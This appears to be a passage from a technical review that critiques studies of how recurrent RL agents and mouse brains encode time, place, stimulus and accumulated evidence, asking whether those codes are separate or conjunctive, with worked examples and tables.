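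A slow rotation that peaks during the delay looks like a time cell, and one that goes from peak to trough looks like a ramping cell. With structured starting weights, sequences of time cells appeared before any training. With random starting weights, no clear sequence appeared even after training, but the agents were about as accurate, so the task did not require one.

Learning to estimate value may explain the ramping cells. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Lin and colleagues used, the value for a successful agent rises by about half over a 40-step delay. On the nonmatch task, they also trained agents with separate recurrent networks for value and policy. Many failed to learn, but in those that succeeded, the value network had many ramping cells and the policy network had almost none. Units in the policy network oscillated instead.

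Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, also found oscillations in a policy network. Their agent had to mark every fourth frame of a video, and the units with the largest weights on that action oscillated most strongly. However, the task requires an output that repeats every four steps, and the policy is computed from a weighted sum of units, so some of those units must repeat too.

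### What the decoders recovered

In the duration task, a linear decoder trained only on correct trials estimated elapsed time equally well on correct and incorrect trials. Lin and colleagues concluded that the encoding of time was separate from the decision about duration, as an earlier study had suggested for the rat striatum.

In these agents, however, the result is nearly guaranteed. The hidden state resets to zero after every trial, and the only randomness described within a trial is in the choice of action. Two trials with the same pair of durations therefore produce the same hidden states until the choice, even if the agent answers only one correctly. The test could find a difference only because some pairs of durations produce more errors than others. In a rat, neural activity varies between identical trials, so the same comparison is more informative.

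The result for the stimulus is stronger evidence about memory. In the nonmatch task, decoders could identify the stimulus throughout the delay. In a control version, where the left choice always earned the reward, their accuracy gradually fell to chance, so the networks kept information about the stimulus only when the agent would need it. Because the researchers trained a separate decoder for each step, these scores do not show whether the code stayed the same over time.

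The activity of single units suggests that it did not. Lin and colleagues correlated each unit's average time course after a left stimulus with its time course after a right one. In a separate code, the stimulus would move the whole curve up or down, and the correlation would be 1. In the nonmatch task, it was negative for most units. If both curves have variance v and correlation ρ, the variance divides into

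$$\text{time part} = \frac{v(1+\rho)}{2}, \qquad \text{interaction} = \frac{v(1-\rho)}{2}$$

so a negative correlation means that the interaction between time and stimulus is larger than the time part. By this measure, the code for time and stimulus was already joint before the agents could move. The correlation does give a unit that barely changes as much weight as one that changes a lot, so it does not measure the interaction's share of the whole population's activity.

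A correlation near 1 is harder to interpret, because it doesn't rule out a constant shift in activity after one of the stimuli. Lin and colleagues found correlations close to 1 for almost all units in the separate value networks, and took this as a sign that these units carried no information about the stimulus. Their conclusion is still plausible, because the expected reward is the same after either stimulus.

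### Lesioning and silencing

To test whether the agents relied on time-tuned units, Lin and colleagues disabled units in two ways. In lesioning, they set the chosen units' hidden and cell states to zero at every step. In silencing, they let the recurrent network run normally, but computed the action from a copy of the hidden state in which the chosen units were set to zero. Silencing therefore removed only the units' direct effect on the action, while lesioning also removed their effect on other units at later steps through the recurrent connections.

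Lin and colleagues disabled between 5 and 125 units at a time, chosen from the time cells, the ramping cells or the whole population. In both tasks, performance fell by similar amounts whichever group the units came from. Many more units had to be silenced than lesioned to cause a drop. They concluded that time and ramping cells contribute largely through the recurrent dynamics, and that the policy relies on information spread over many units.

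This comparison was unlikely to isolate the role of time-tuned units, because the groups overlapped. If 100 of the 128 units were time cells, a random group of 20 would contain about 16 of them. When a group needed more time or ramping cells than an agent had, the researchers added other units, so large groups became even more alike. Comparing the most strongly tuned units with the least tuned ones, matched for overall activity, would be a better test. Even then, disabling a unit removes everything it encodes, so a difference would not prove that the loss of information about time caused it.

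The larger effect of lesioning may also come from changes that build up over time. A lesion alters the network's state at every step, and over a 40-step delay these changes can add up to states that the network never normally produces. Silencing alters only what the output layers receive.

### Letting the agent move

For the version with movement, Lin and colleagues placed the nonmatch task in a small triangular arena. The agent had a recurrent layer of 256 LSTM units and received an overhead image of the arena that showed its own position. It had to walk to the stimulus on the left or right side and interact with it to begin the delay. It could then move freely until it was time to choose the opposite side.

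Units still had repeatable time courses, but they also responded to the agent's location. The researchers show two units whose maps of activity across the arena changed with the stimulus, and compare them to splitter cells in the hippocampus.

Every image shows the agent's location, so a unit can respond to location without any memory. If that response changes depending on which stimulus came earlier, the change could be evidence of memory, provided that nothing else differs between the two kinds of trial. Two example units also give little evidence of how common the effect is. Lin and colleagues relied on a measure of information for the whole population.

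### What the shuffle test measures

For stimulus s, time t and location l, they gave each unit the score

$$I = \sum_{s,t,l} p(s,t,l)\,\lambda(s,t,l)\,\log_2\frac{\lambda(s,t,l)}{\bar\lambda}$$

where p is how often a combination occurs, λ(s,t,l) is the unit's average activity at that combination, and λ̄ is its overall average. The score is zero if the average activity is the same everywhere. To test one variable, the researchers replaced its values with random draws and recalculated the score. The drop measures how much that variable adds to the other two.

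A smaller example, with two places and two stimuli, shows what we can learn from a drop. The table lists activities for near-left, near-right, far-left and far-right, in that order.

| Unit | Activity | Score | Place shuffled | Stimulus shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place only | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Place and stimulus, additive | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| One combination only | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

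Shuffling either variable lowers the score of both the additive unit and the unit that responds to one combination. The test can therefore show that activity depends on two variables, but not whether their effects interact.

In the tasks without movement, shuffling time and shuffling the stimulus both lowered the scores significantly (p < 0.00001). When the agents could move, only shuffling location lowered them significantly. The table gives the p-value for each shuffle, including in a control version where the left choice was always correct.

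| Task with movement | Location | Time | Stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus must be remembered | 0.00001 | 0.117 | 0.144 |
| Left always correct | 0.00001 | 0.468 | 0.330 |

If the units strongly encoded all three variables, and the variables were not redundant, each shuffle should have lowered the scores. These results look more like a code dominated by location. Lin and colleagues write that only location was significantly encoded, and they suggest that apparent tuning to time may reflect other variables that change with time. They seem to use "conjunctive" to mean that one population carries information about several variables that are hard to separate, which is a weaker claim than saying that the variables interact.

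But the p-values for time and stimulus do not show that this information was absent. The agents learned to choose the opposite side, so either their hidden state or their position must have preserved the stimulus through the delay.

The statistical test could also have missed real drops. Lin and colleagues describe the Kruskal–Wallis test as a paired test, but it compares the scores before and after shuffling as two separate groups, without matching them by unit. If 5,000 units had scores spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1, and shuffling time lowered every score by 0.01, a paired test would easily detect the drop, but the Kruskal–Wallis test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

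The researchers also applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. If the reported values include a correction for three comparisons, the uncorrected values for time and stimulus were about 0.039 and 0.048, both below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The opposite error is also possible, because units in the same agent are not independent and counting each one separately can make weak evidence look strong. It would be more informative to calculate the average drop for each of the 50 agents and report its size with a confidence interval.

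### Different paths after different stimuli

Even a correct test of the drops would leave the problem of paths. Suppose an agent crosses a row of five cells during the delay, from left to right after a left stimulus and from right to left after a right one. One unit encodes only elapsed time, with activity 1 at the first step and 5 at the last. Sorted by place, its activity is:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
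|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a left stimulus | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After a right stimulus | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The average is 3 in every cell and 3 after either stimulus, so an analysis of place and stimulus would attribute all the variance to their interaction. The unit would look like a perfect splitter cell even though it encodes neither variable.

The shuffle test fails here as well, because none of the three variables would appear to matter. Shuffling time leaves the score unchanged because location and stimulus together determine the time. Shuffling location or stimulus also has no effect, because time is still available. The real agents' activity did not fit this pattern entirely, since shuffling location lowered the scores, but partial overlap between the variables would reduce the drops for time and stimulus in the same way.

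In the experiment, the agent almost certainly took different paths after the two stimuli. It had to walk to the stimulus to start the delay, so it began the delay on the left after a left stimulus and on the right after a right one. In the memory task, it also had a reason to move towards the opposite side while it waited. Its position, instead of its hidden state, could then store the stimulus.

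The control version does not rule this out. Activity over time differed between the two stimuli in the memory task but not in the control, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the need for memory. But in the control, the agent has to go left after either stimulus, so its paths could soon become similar. If its paths stayed different in the memory task, that would produce the same contrast.

The deciding analysis would compare the two stimuli on matched paths. In existing recordings, an experimenter could keep only pairs of moments with the same location, the same elapsed time and the same last several positions. If too few such pairs exist, the experimenter could control the images directly. Since the images are the agent's only input, the experimenter could guide the agent to the same cell from either side, then show identical images for the rest of the delay. Any remaining difference between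 the hidden states would have to come from earlier in the trial.

If different paths caused the splitting, the effect of the stimulus would shrink towards zero on matched paths. If the effect remained, a regression with interaction terms could test whether it varied with location. This test would need enough different paths for each location to occur at many times after each stimulus. Location might account for most of the variance in either a separate or a joint code, so finding that it does would not distinguish between them.

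This design has two weaknesses. The hidden state may keep a trace of the first few steps, which still differ. Showing the same images to an untrained network would reveal how much of that trace survives without learning. Unfamiliar paths could also produce unusual hidden states, so the experimenter should use paths that the agent sometimes takes by itself.

### Later work on splitter-like units

Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, avoid much of the path problem by comparing activity in the central corridor of a T-maze, which both routes share. They trained agents to alternate between left and right turns, then measured how similar activity was on left-turn and right-turn trials at each position in the corridor. Activity differed near the start of the corridor in all agents, but the difference grew again near the end only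 in agents that also learned to predict their next internal state.

The early difference does not require learning, since even a prediction network with random weights showed it. In the main version, the agent's input was a fading sum of its recent observations, which still included the arm it had come from. The late difference is more interesting, although the prediction network also receives the agent's action as an input, which could contribute to the difference at the turn itself. A recurrent version without the sum of past observations gave a similar result. In neither version does a similarity score show whether the effects of place and route interact.

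Liu and Borisyuk (2024) made the most direct attempt to control for behaviour, in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*. Their agents used a 64-unit GRU and reached a goal either through a long corridor or through a shortcut that was sometimes open. Hidden states recorded before the agent entered the corridor differed depending on which route it was about to take, and the difference grew with training. To check whether changes in behaviour explained this growth, the researchers recorded one agent's actions and made every agent follow them, and the difference still grew.

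This control rules out changes in behaviour during training as an explanation, because every network received the same inputs. But on the recorded paths, an agent heading for the shortcut still passes through different places and faces different directions from one heading for the long way round, and trained networks may respond more strongly to those differences. Comparing only moments with the same position, direction and recent observations would test whether the network also encodes the planned route.

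*Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) describes networks trained to predict movements through a branching maze, in which some recurrent units are tuned to particular paths. It suggests that this tuning can reflect the path so far. The examples are selected units, so they show that such tuning occurs but not how much of the population's activity it explains.

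In the hippocampal model in *GATE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the simulated animal runs along the same track whatever cue it has seen, which removes the path problem. After training, some units respond to place differently depending on the cue, while others respond to place alone. The architecture favours this interaction from the start, because a position signal controls when a unit can respond to the stored cue. The model therefore shows that such gating can produce splitter cells, but not that an ordinary recurrent agent would learn to combine place and memory in this way.

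## Adding accumulated evidence to a navigation task

In the accumulating-towers task, an animal or agent moves down a corridor as towers appear briefly on the left and right. At the end, it must turn to the side that had more towers. The accumulated evidence is the running count of right towers minus left towers.

*Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences* (Brown, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the version for mice. A mouse with its head held still runs on a foam ball through a virtual corridor shown on screens. The first 30 centimetres are empty, the next 200 contain towers, and the last 100 are a delay. A tower appears when the mouse is within 10 centimetres of it and vanishes 200 milliseconds later, so the mouse has to remember what it has passed.

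The correct turn depends only on the evidence, and position matters only for knowing when to turn. Separate codes for evidence and position are therefore enough, as in the basic corridor task.

### Neurons tuned to position and evidence

In 2021, Nieh and colleagues reported that the mouse hippocampus combines position and accumulated evidence. Many of the neurons they recorded were active only near a particular combination of the two, for example halfway down the corridor after the mouse had seen two more towers on the right than on the left. When they reduced the activity of the whole population to a few dimensions, both position and evidence varied in an orderly way across that space.

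The evidence that the code is conjunctive has to come from the tuning of the neurons, because separate codes would also produce an orderly map. If one unit encoded position and another encoded evidence, the population's activity would fill a flat sheet on which both variables varied smoothly.

That tuning is easy to misjudge, because evidence is always near zero at the start of the corridor and spreads out later. Suppose an experimenter records at two places, one after two towers and one after ten, and each tower is equally likely to be on either side. A unit whose activity is 1 at the first place and 0 at the second, whatever the evidence, averages 0.67 when the evidence is 0, 0.55 when it is +2 or −2, and 0 when it is further from zero. The unit appears to prefer balanced evidence, although it encodes only position. Brown and colleagues point out this problem and correct for it by fitting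 position and evidence together. After the correction, 25% of the 3,144 hippocampal neurons from Nieh and colleagues' seven mice still had significant evidence tuning.

### A network with a built-in map

*A Multi-Region Brain Model to Elucidate the Role of Hippocampus* (Xie, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning agents to investigate where this joint tuning comes from and whether it helps learning. The maze has 20 positions, 12 of which can have towers, and the agent sees five positions ahead.

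At each step, a small feedforward network uses the agent's view to estimate how much the evidence has just changed. This estimate and the agent's movement update three grid modules, modelled on the grid cells of the entorhinal cortex. Each module is a square sheet of units with opposite edges joined, and exactly one unit is active at a time. The sheets measure 7 by 7, 8 by 8 and 11 by 11, which makes 234 units in total. Moving forward shifts the active unit one place along one axis, so each module counts forward steps and starts again after 7, 8 or 11.

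The grid modules feed a layer of 800 units that stands for the hippocampus. In most of the successful versions, this layer also receives the current view s:

$$h = \max(0,\ W_g\, g + W_s\, s)$$

Here g is the activity of all the grid units. The weights W_g are random and fixed, while a simple associative rule sets W_s. A recurrent network of 32 units, trained by reinforcement learning, takes h as input and chooses whether to go forward, left or right.

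The main comparison is between a joint and a disjoint grid code. In the joint code, every module uses one axis for position and the other for evidence. If the agent moves three steps and the evidence changes by +1, −1 and +1, the active unit follows a zigzag path. In the disjoint code, some modules track only position and others only evidence. In Xie and colleagues' diagram, the first two modules track position and the third tracks evidence.

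| Model | Grid modules encode | Hippocampal layer receives |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | No grid modules | No hippocampal layer; the policy receives the view |
| M0+ | No grid modules | No hippocampal layer; the policy receives the view and the changes in position and evidence |
| M1 | Position | Grid activity |
| M2 | Position | Grid activity and view |
| M3 | Position and evidence jointly | Grid activity |
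| M4 | Position and evidence in different modules | Grid activity and view |
| M5 | Position and evidence jointly | Grid activity and view |

M0 and M0+ are simple recurrent networks with 1,076 units, to match the total size of the other models. Comparing M4 with M5 is the fairest test of the joint code, because they differ only in how their grid modules divide the work. M3 has no disjoint counterpart for a similar comparison.

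### Learning the task

Xie and colleagues trained each model three times for 17,400 episodes. In their main results, M3 and M5 learned faster than M4, M0 and M0+ did poorly, and M1 and M2 never rose above chance. They concluded that joint grid coding makes learning efficient.

A table in an appendix lists the models' percentage of correct turns at four learning rates, which set how much each update changes the weights. The percentages are for the last 100 episodes, averaged over the three runs.

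| Learning rate | M0 | M0+ | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 59.3 | 72.0 | 49.3 | 50.3 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 95.0 |
| 0.0001 | 68.7 | 81.7 | 47.3 | 49.0 | 97.0 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| 0.0005 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 49.0 | 96.3 | 76.7 | 97.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 67.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 |

The main results used a rate of 0.0005 for M1 to M5, but M4 was unstable at that rate. At 0.0001, M4 finished with 298 correct episodes out of 300 and M5 with 297. An agent can therefore learn the task about as well with a disjoint code, which contradicts the paper's claim that grid cells must encode the two variables jointly for effective decisions.

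A joint code might still speed up learning. Xie and colleagues redrew the learning curves with M4 at its better rate and report that their conclusions did not change. But M5 kept the rate of 0.0005, so its updates were five times larger, which alone could make it learn faster. The results suggest that joint models tolerate large updates better, although with only three runs per model, one failed run can shift an average by many points.

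M5 also seemed to move more efficiently. At a rate of 0.0005, it took 19.7 steps per episode, close to the minimum for this maze, while M4 took 28.0. At 0.0001, however, M5 took 27.7 steps and M4 took 25.5.

The joint and disjoint codes also differ in how many grid units they can use, which could affect learning. A disjoint module uses only one axis of its sheet, so at most 7 + 8 + 11 = 26 of the 234 grid units are ever active, while the joint code can use all of them. Comparing the joint code with a disjoint code that has as many active units would show how much of any advantage comes from joint coding itself.

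### Why the baselines failed

M1 could not learn the task because its policy receives no information about the towers. In M2, the policy receives information about the towers as they appear, but a recurrent network of 32 units has to count them, and it did not learn to do so.

M0+, the most informative baseline, receives the changes in position and evidence at every step, yet its best result was 81.7%. Xie and colleagues take this to suggest that the entorhinal and hippocampal circuit is critical for adding up information over time. However, the grid modules in M3 to M5 add up the changes by design, while M0+ has to learn to do so. The comparison lacks a recurrent network that receives the running totals themselves. If such a network learned as fast as M5, the benefit would come from having a reliable counter, whether or not it used a grid code.

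The baselines were also simple recurrent networks without gates. Xie and colleagues tested versions with about 158 units, which had roughly as many trained weights as M5. These still did worse, so size was not the main problem. They did not test a GRU or LSTM, which can learn this task.

### Place fields and choice-specific units

To compare the models with mice, Xie and colleagues plotted the average activity of each hippocampal unit at every combination of position and evidence. In the joint models, units were active in small patches, as Nieh and colleagues had found in mice. In M4, the activity formed stripes.

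These patterns follow almost directly from the grid codes. In the disjoint code, the grid input to a hippocampal unit has the form

$$A(p) + B(e)$$

where p is position and e is evidence. A position with a high A raises the unit's activity at every level of evidence, which draws a stripe across the plot. A level of evidence with a high B draws a stripe along the corridor. In the joint code, almost every combination of position and evidence activates a different set of grid units, and the random weights give each set its own effect on the hippocampal unit. The result is a scatter of patches.

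As in the networks of Fanthomme and Monasson, setting negative activity to zero creates some interaction even in the disjoint model. With only grid input, 20 positions, 11 levels of evidence and all combinations equally common, the interaction accounts for about 12% of the variance in the disjoint hippocampal code and 79% in the joint one. These figures are averages over random weights, without any training. In M3, which has only grid input, learning affects the fields only through the estimates of how the evidence changes.

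Xie and colleagues also applied an information test that Nieh and colleagues had used on the mouse data. M4 passed, as did M3 and M5. But like the shuffle test of Lin and colleagues, the information test cannot show whether the effects of the two variables interact.

As in the mice, some hippocampal units in the joint models were choice-specific: their activity carried significant information about position on trials with one choice but not the other. M4 had no sequence of such units, and adding recurrent connections within the hippocampal layer of M2 or M4 did not produce one. However, those connections came from a simple associative rule, so connections trained on the task might still create joint tuning.

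### What the principal components leave out

Xie and colleagues then plotted the hippocampal activity along its three largest principal components. Only M5 showed visibly separate clusters for the agent's current position and for the difference in towers at that position. The researchers suggest that this arrangement is critical for efficient learning, but M3 reached 97.0% correct without showing it.

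Accumulated evidence, the one variable that determines the correct turn, did not separate in any model. Xie and colleagues call this counterintuitive because the grid modules send the evidence to the hippocampal layer, but a joint code makes this result likely. In the calculation above, the part of the activity that depends on evidence alone accounts for only about 10% of the variance, and 11 levels of evidence can spread it over ten dimensions, so a plot of three dimensions can easily miss it. M5 turned correctly in 99% of its final episodes at the better learning rate, so the evidence was clearly available to its policy. A decoder trained on all 800 units would have been a better test than the plots.

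### Two circuits that gate evidence by position

Xie and colleagues predict that grid cells in real mice encode evidence along with position, and they are collecting recordings that could confirm or refute this. Their simulations cannot show that jointly tuned grid cells are the only possible source of joint tuning in the hippocampus, because they compare only a few hand-designed circuits.

Brown and colleagues describe a circuit that produces such tuning without grid cells. Many neurons in this task fire one after another as the mouse runs, instead of staying active throughout, so the brain must pass the count from one group of neurons to the next. In both of their models, a signal for the current position switches on one group at a time, and connections from the previous group carry the count forward.

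The models differ in how each group stores the count. In the competing chains model, each position has one neuron for the left and one for the right, and the difference between their firing rates represents the evidence. In the bump model, each position has a row of neurons, each tuned to a different level of evidence, and a tower shifts the peak of activity along the row. Leaving out the dynamics, the activity is

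$$\text{chains: } g_i(p)\,(c \pm k e), \qquad \text{bump: } g_i(p)\, b(e - e_j)$$

where g_i(p) is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere, c and k are constants, and b is a curve that peaks when the evidence equals the neuron's preferred level e_j.

Both codes are conjunctive, because evidence affects a neuron only at that neuron's position. However, the interaction between position and evidence accounts for about 28% of the variance in the chains code and 83% in the bump code, if there are ten positions, evidence runs from −5 to 5, each chain neuron stops firing at one extreme of evidence, and the bump is one neuron wide.

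At any one position, a linear decoder can tell which side is ahead from either code, but it can pick out an intermediate value, such as exactly two more towers on the right, only from the bump code. The bump code needs many more neurons, and the towers task does not require picking out intermediate values.

### Different codes in different brain regions

Brown and colleagues compared the models with recordings of 14,247 neurons from 26 mice, including recordings by Nieh and colleagues. The chains model predicts monotonic evidence tuning, in which a neuron's activity only rises or only falls as the evidence shifts to the right, whereas the bump model predicts narrow tuning around intermediate values.

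| Region | Neurons recorded | Tuned to evidence | Typical tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 1,720 | 56% | Monotonic and broad |
| Retrosplenial cortex | 8,579 | 48% | Mostly monotonic, some narrow |
| Hippocampus | 3,144 | 25% | Narrow, with peaks across the range |
| Dorsomedial striatum | 804 | 41% | Mostly monotonic, mainly in the delay |

All four regions carry information about the same two variables, but the hippocampus fits the bump model and the two cortical regions fit the chains model better. The analysis is less informative about whether each code is joint, because Brown and colleagues fitted every neuron with a position curve multiplied by an evidence curve. This assumes that the two variables interact, and they did not compare it with an additive model.

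The cortical codes also changed along the corridor. While towers were still appearing, a linear decoder could estimate the amount of evidence even among trials with the same correct side. During the delay, its performance fell to chance and more neurons encoded the upcoming choice. Neither basic model predicts this change, so Brown and colleagues either added neurons that encode only which side has had more towers or made the chains slightly unstable late in the corridor.

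Narrow tuning made decoding difficult in the hippocampus because the recorded neurons had to cover every combination of position and evidence, and there were only about 113 evidence-tuned neurons per mouse. A nonlinear method still decoded the evidence with better-than-chance accuracy.

Where the counting happens cannot be inferred from tuning alone. Brown and colleagues note that one region could add up the towers with a position-independent code, and another could then combine the result with position. They propose stimulating a single neuron or a small group with similar tuning. In the chains model with mutual inhibition, this should raise activity in the same chain at all later positions and lower it in the other chain. In the bump model, it should change the activity of only a few later neurons, raising some and lowering others. Nobody has yet done this in mice during an evidence accumulation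 task, but it would be easy to do in an artificial network.

### Agents that had to learn their own code

Xie and colleagues designed their grid code by hand, and Brown and colleagues specified their circuits. Testing whether training produces a conjunctive code requires agents that start without either. Mochizuki-Freeman, Maini and Tiganj (2023), in *Characterizing neural activity in cognitively inspired RL agents*, trained such agents on a simplified version of the task. At each step the agent received three inputs, which signaled a tower on the left, a tower on the right and the wall at the end. The track was 300 steps long, with up to 14 towers on each side.

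Agents with a GRU earned an average reward of 9.98 out of 10, compared with 4.48 for agents with a simple recurrent network. Gating therefore greatly improves counting, and a GRU might have given Xie and colleagues a much stronger baseline.

Some GRU units responded most at particular levels of evidence, somewhat like neurons in the mouse hippocampus. GRUs with frozen random recurrent weights also had some tuned units, though fewer clear ones, so training does not explain all of this tuning. Mochizuki-Freeman and colleagues did not test whether the tuning depended on position. The task gave the agents little incentive to track position, because their input showed when they had reached the wall and the researchers set the discount factor to zero, so future rewards did not affect the value estimates.

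On tracks of 10,000 steps, which took them farther from the start than they had ever been in training, the GRU agents still earned 8.43. This corresponds to about 84% correct turns if wrong turns earn nothing. If the effect of evidence on the hidden state had depended strongly on position or elapsed time, the policy should have failed to use it correctly on such long tracks. The result suggests that the part of the code that guided the turn was largely separate from position, although direct tests on the hidden states would be more convincing.

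In the later study *Incorporating a cognitive model for evidence accumulation into deep reinforcement learning agents*, Mochizuki-Freeman, Kabir and Tiganj (2024) replaced the three simple inputs with images of a corridor much like the one mice see. GRU and LSTM agents learned the task, while simple recurrent agents did not within 12 million steps. Activity in the GRU and LSTM units mostly rose or fell with the evidence. Units tuned to intermediate levels of evidence appeared only in agents with a built-in module, whose fixed weights turn gradually decaying signals into a sequence of peaks.

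The researchers contrast the GRU and LSTM units with the hippocampus, but the units' monotonic tuning resembles what Brown and colleagues later found in the cortex. Training on reward alone may favour a graded code because such a code is enough to decide which side has more evidence. The resemblance is tentative, since the plots sort activity by evidence without accounting for position. The agents could also turn up to 15 degrees to either side as they moved down the corridor, so some of the apparent evidence tuning may reflect the direction they faced and what they saw.

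*Geometry of abstract learned knowledge in deep RL agents* (Mochizuki-Freeman, Kabir and colleagues, 2024) reports that the activity of trained agents lay on a low-dimensional surface spanned by the task's variables, as in mice. Separate and conjunctive codes can both form such a surface, so this finding does not show which one the agents learned.

Training can produce a joint code for position and count in other settings. *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (2020) describes a model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex that learned a task in which rodents run laps of a track and receive a reward every fourth lap. Some of the rodents' hippocampal cells fire at one place on only one of the four laps, and the trained model developed similar units. Count and place are harder to represent separately in this task, because the same place predicts a reward on one lap and none on the others.

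Berg (2025), in *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents*, added a grid-like circuit to an LSTM agent in a foraging task and found that it did not change how fast the agent learned. But the circuit showed signs of encoding the distance to predators, which it was not designed to do.

In the towers task, the delay region would be a good place to test a trained GRU agent for joint coding of evidence and position. It has no towers, so the evidence stays fixed while the position changes, and every final count can occur at every position. An experimenter could compare counts with the same sign, such as 1 and 4, so that the correct turn stays the same, and fit additive and interaction models to the hidden states of trained and untrained agents. If the agents kept only the choice by then, as the cortical recordings suggest they might, the test would have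 to move to the last part of the corridor that has towers and use only counts that occur at all the positions compared.

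## When added information stays separate, and why

Adding a second variable to a navigation task does not always produce a joint code. In *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference*, Low and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks to estimate their position on a circular track and report which of two contexts they were in. The networks encoded position and context almost separately.

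### Two aligned maps

These were simple recurrent networks whose activity could not fall below zero. They received a velocity at every step and, about once every 50 steps, a short pulse that signalled a change of context. To track position and context, they had to add up the velocities and store the last pulse. The training algorithm compared their outputs with the true position and context at every step, and did not use rewards. The trained networks always output the right context, and after 300 steps their position estimates were off by about 8 degrees on average.

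Along the three largest principal components, the activity formed two rings, one for each context. Each ring mapped the track, and matching positions on the two rings lay opposite each other. The shift between the rings at position x, d(x), is the difference between the average hidden states at that position in the two contexts. The code is separate if d(x) is the same at every position.

The task requires only part of this alignment. The position output is linear, with weights D, and must be the same in both contexts, so D d(x) has to be zero. In a network of N units, the shift d(x) could still vary freely with position in the remaining N − 2 dimensions. The context output adds only a weak constraint, since a linear decoder can read the cue even from the fully conjunctive 20-unit code for the corridor.

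Low and colleagues found that the shifts were similar but not identical across positions, and varied within only two dimensions. For comparison, they randomly rotated the rings within the dimensions that the position output ignores, which keeps the alignment the task requires. The real shifts were much closer to constant than the shifts between the rotated rings. The direction between the real rings was also nearly perpendicular to the directions that encode position, so the code comes close to meeting Ostojic and Fusi's stricter definition.

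The researchers suggest that networks learn this arrangement because it is faster. If the shift is constant, the input weights can move the activity to the other ring in a single step. A shift that varied with position would need several steps of recurrent processing, and the outputs could be wrong in the meantime. Training networks without penalising errors just after a pulse would test this explanation.

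### Why single units appear to remap

A neuron remaps when it changes where or how strongly it fires. By Low and colleagues' measure, their units remapped about as much as neurons in the mouse entorhinal cortex. This seems to conflict with a nearly separate code, in which a change of context should only raise or lower a unit's whole activity curve.

The measure may be part of the explanation. It is one minus the cosine similarity between a unit's activity across positions in the two contexts, so a uniform rise in activity can change it. If a unit's activity at four positions is (1, 0, 0, 0) in one context and (2, 1, 1, 1) in the other, the score is 0.24, although the peak has not moved.

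A small interaction can also move a peak, as in this unit:

| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Context 2 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The unit prefers position A in the first context and position B in the second, but the interaction between position and context accounts for only 1% of its variance, and context accounts for the rest. Counting the units that change their preferred position can therefore make a nearly separate code look conjunctive.

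The same arrangement appeared in harder versions of the task. With two-dimensional positions, the two rings became two aligned doughnut-shaped surfaces. With three contexts, the network formed three aligned rings at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Alignment was less consistent in the mouse recordings. In four sessions in which the neurons switched between three or four maps, 13 of 18 pairs of maps were more aligned than expected by chance, and the other five pairs all came from one mouse.

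### When beliefs can be stored apart

In the ring task, the context can change anywhere on the track, and no output depends on position and context together. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition under which a network can represent variables separately without losing information.

They consider a network that predicts a sequence of symbols, or tokens, produced by several hidden processes running side by side. To predict well, the network needs a belief about the hidden states. If the row vector η contains this belief, the belief after a new token x is

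$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\, \mathbf{1}}$$

The matrix T^(x) holds the probabilities of moving from one hidden state to another while producing x. Multiplying by the column of ones adds up the entries, so the division makes the new belief sum to one. The processes are conditionally independent if, for every token,

$$T^{(x)} = T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)} \otimes \dots \otimes T_N^{(x)}$$

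where the tensor product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the next. In words, anyone who has seen the token can update the belief about each process without considering the others. The processes may still influence one another through the symbols they produce.

Suppose the initial belief is a product, η₁ ⊗ … ⊗ η_N, which means that knowing the state of one process would reveal nothing about the rest. Since

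$$(\eta_1 \otimes \eta_2)(T_1 \otimes T_2) = (\eta_1 T_1) \otimes (\eta_2 T_2)$$

the belief remains a product after every token. Shai and colleagues then prove that a linear map takes every such belief to

$$\eta_1 \oplus \eta_2 \oplus \dots \oplus \eta_N$$

without losing information. The symbol ⊕ means that each process has its own subspace, at right angles to the others.

Two processes with two states each show how this works. Let p be the probability that the first process is in state 1, and q the same for the second. The joint belief has four entries:

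$$pq,\quad p(1-q),\quad (1-p)q,\quad (1-p)(1-q)$$

Adding the first two entries gives p, and adding the first and third gives q. Each of the four entries is p or 1 − p multiplied by q or 1 − q, so a network can store just p and q, each along its own direction. Storing them this way is a separate code for the two beliefs, whereas the four-entry version contains an interaction, pq.

The condition matters because some beliefs are not products. If the two processes are certain to be in the same state, and each state is equally likely, the joint belief is (½, 0, 0, ½). If they are unrelated, it is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). In both cases p = q = ½, so a network that stored only p and q could not distinguish the two.

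The theorem is about storage, so it does not guarantee that an output layer can use what is stored. In the Rune T-Maze of *ALER*, an agent that is certain of the cue and the rule has a product belief, because neither variable gives it any further information about the other. It could store the two variables separately without loss, but a linear policy head could not compute the required turn from that code.

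### Five hidden processes

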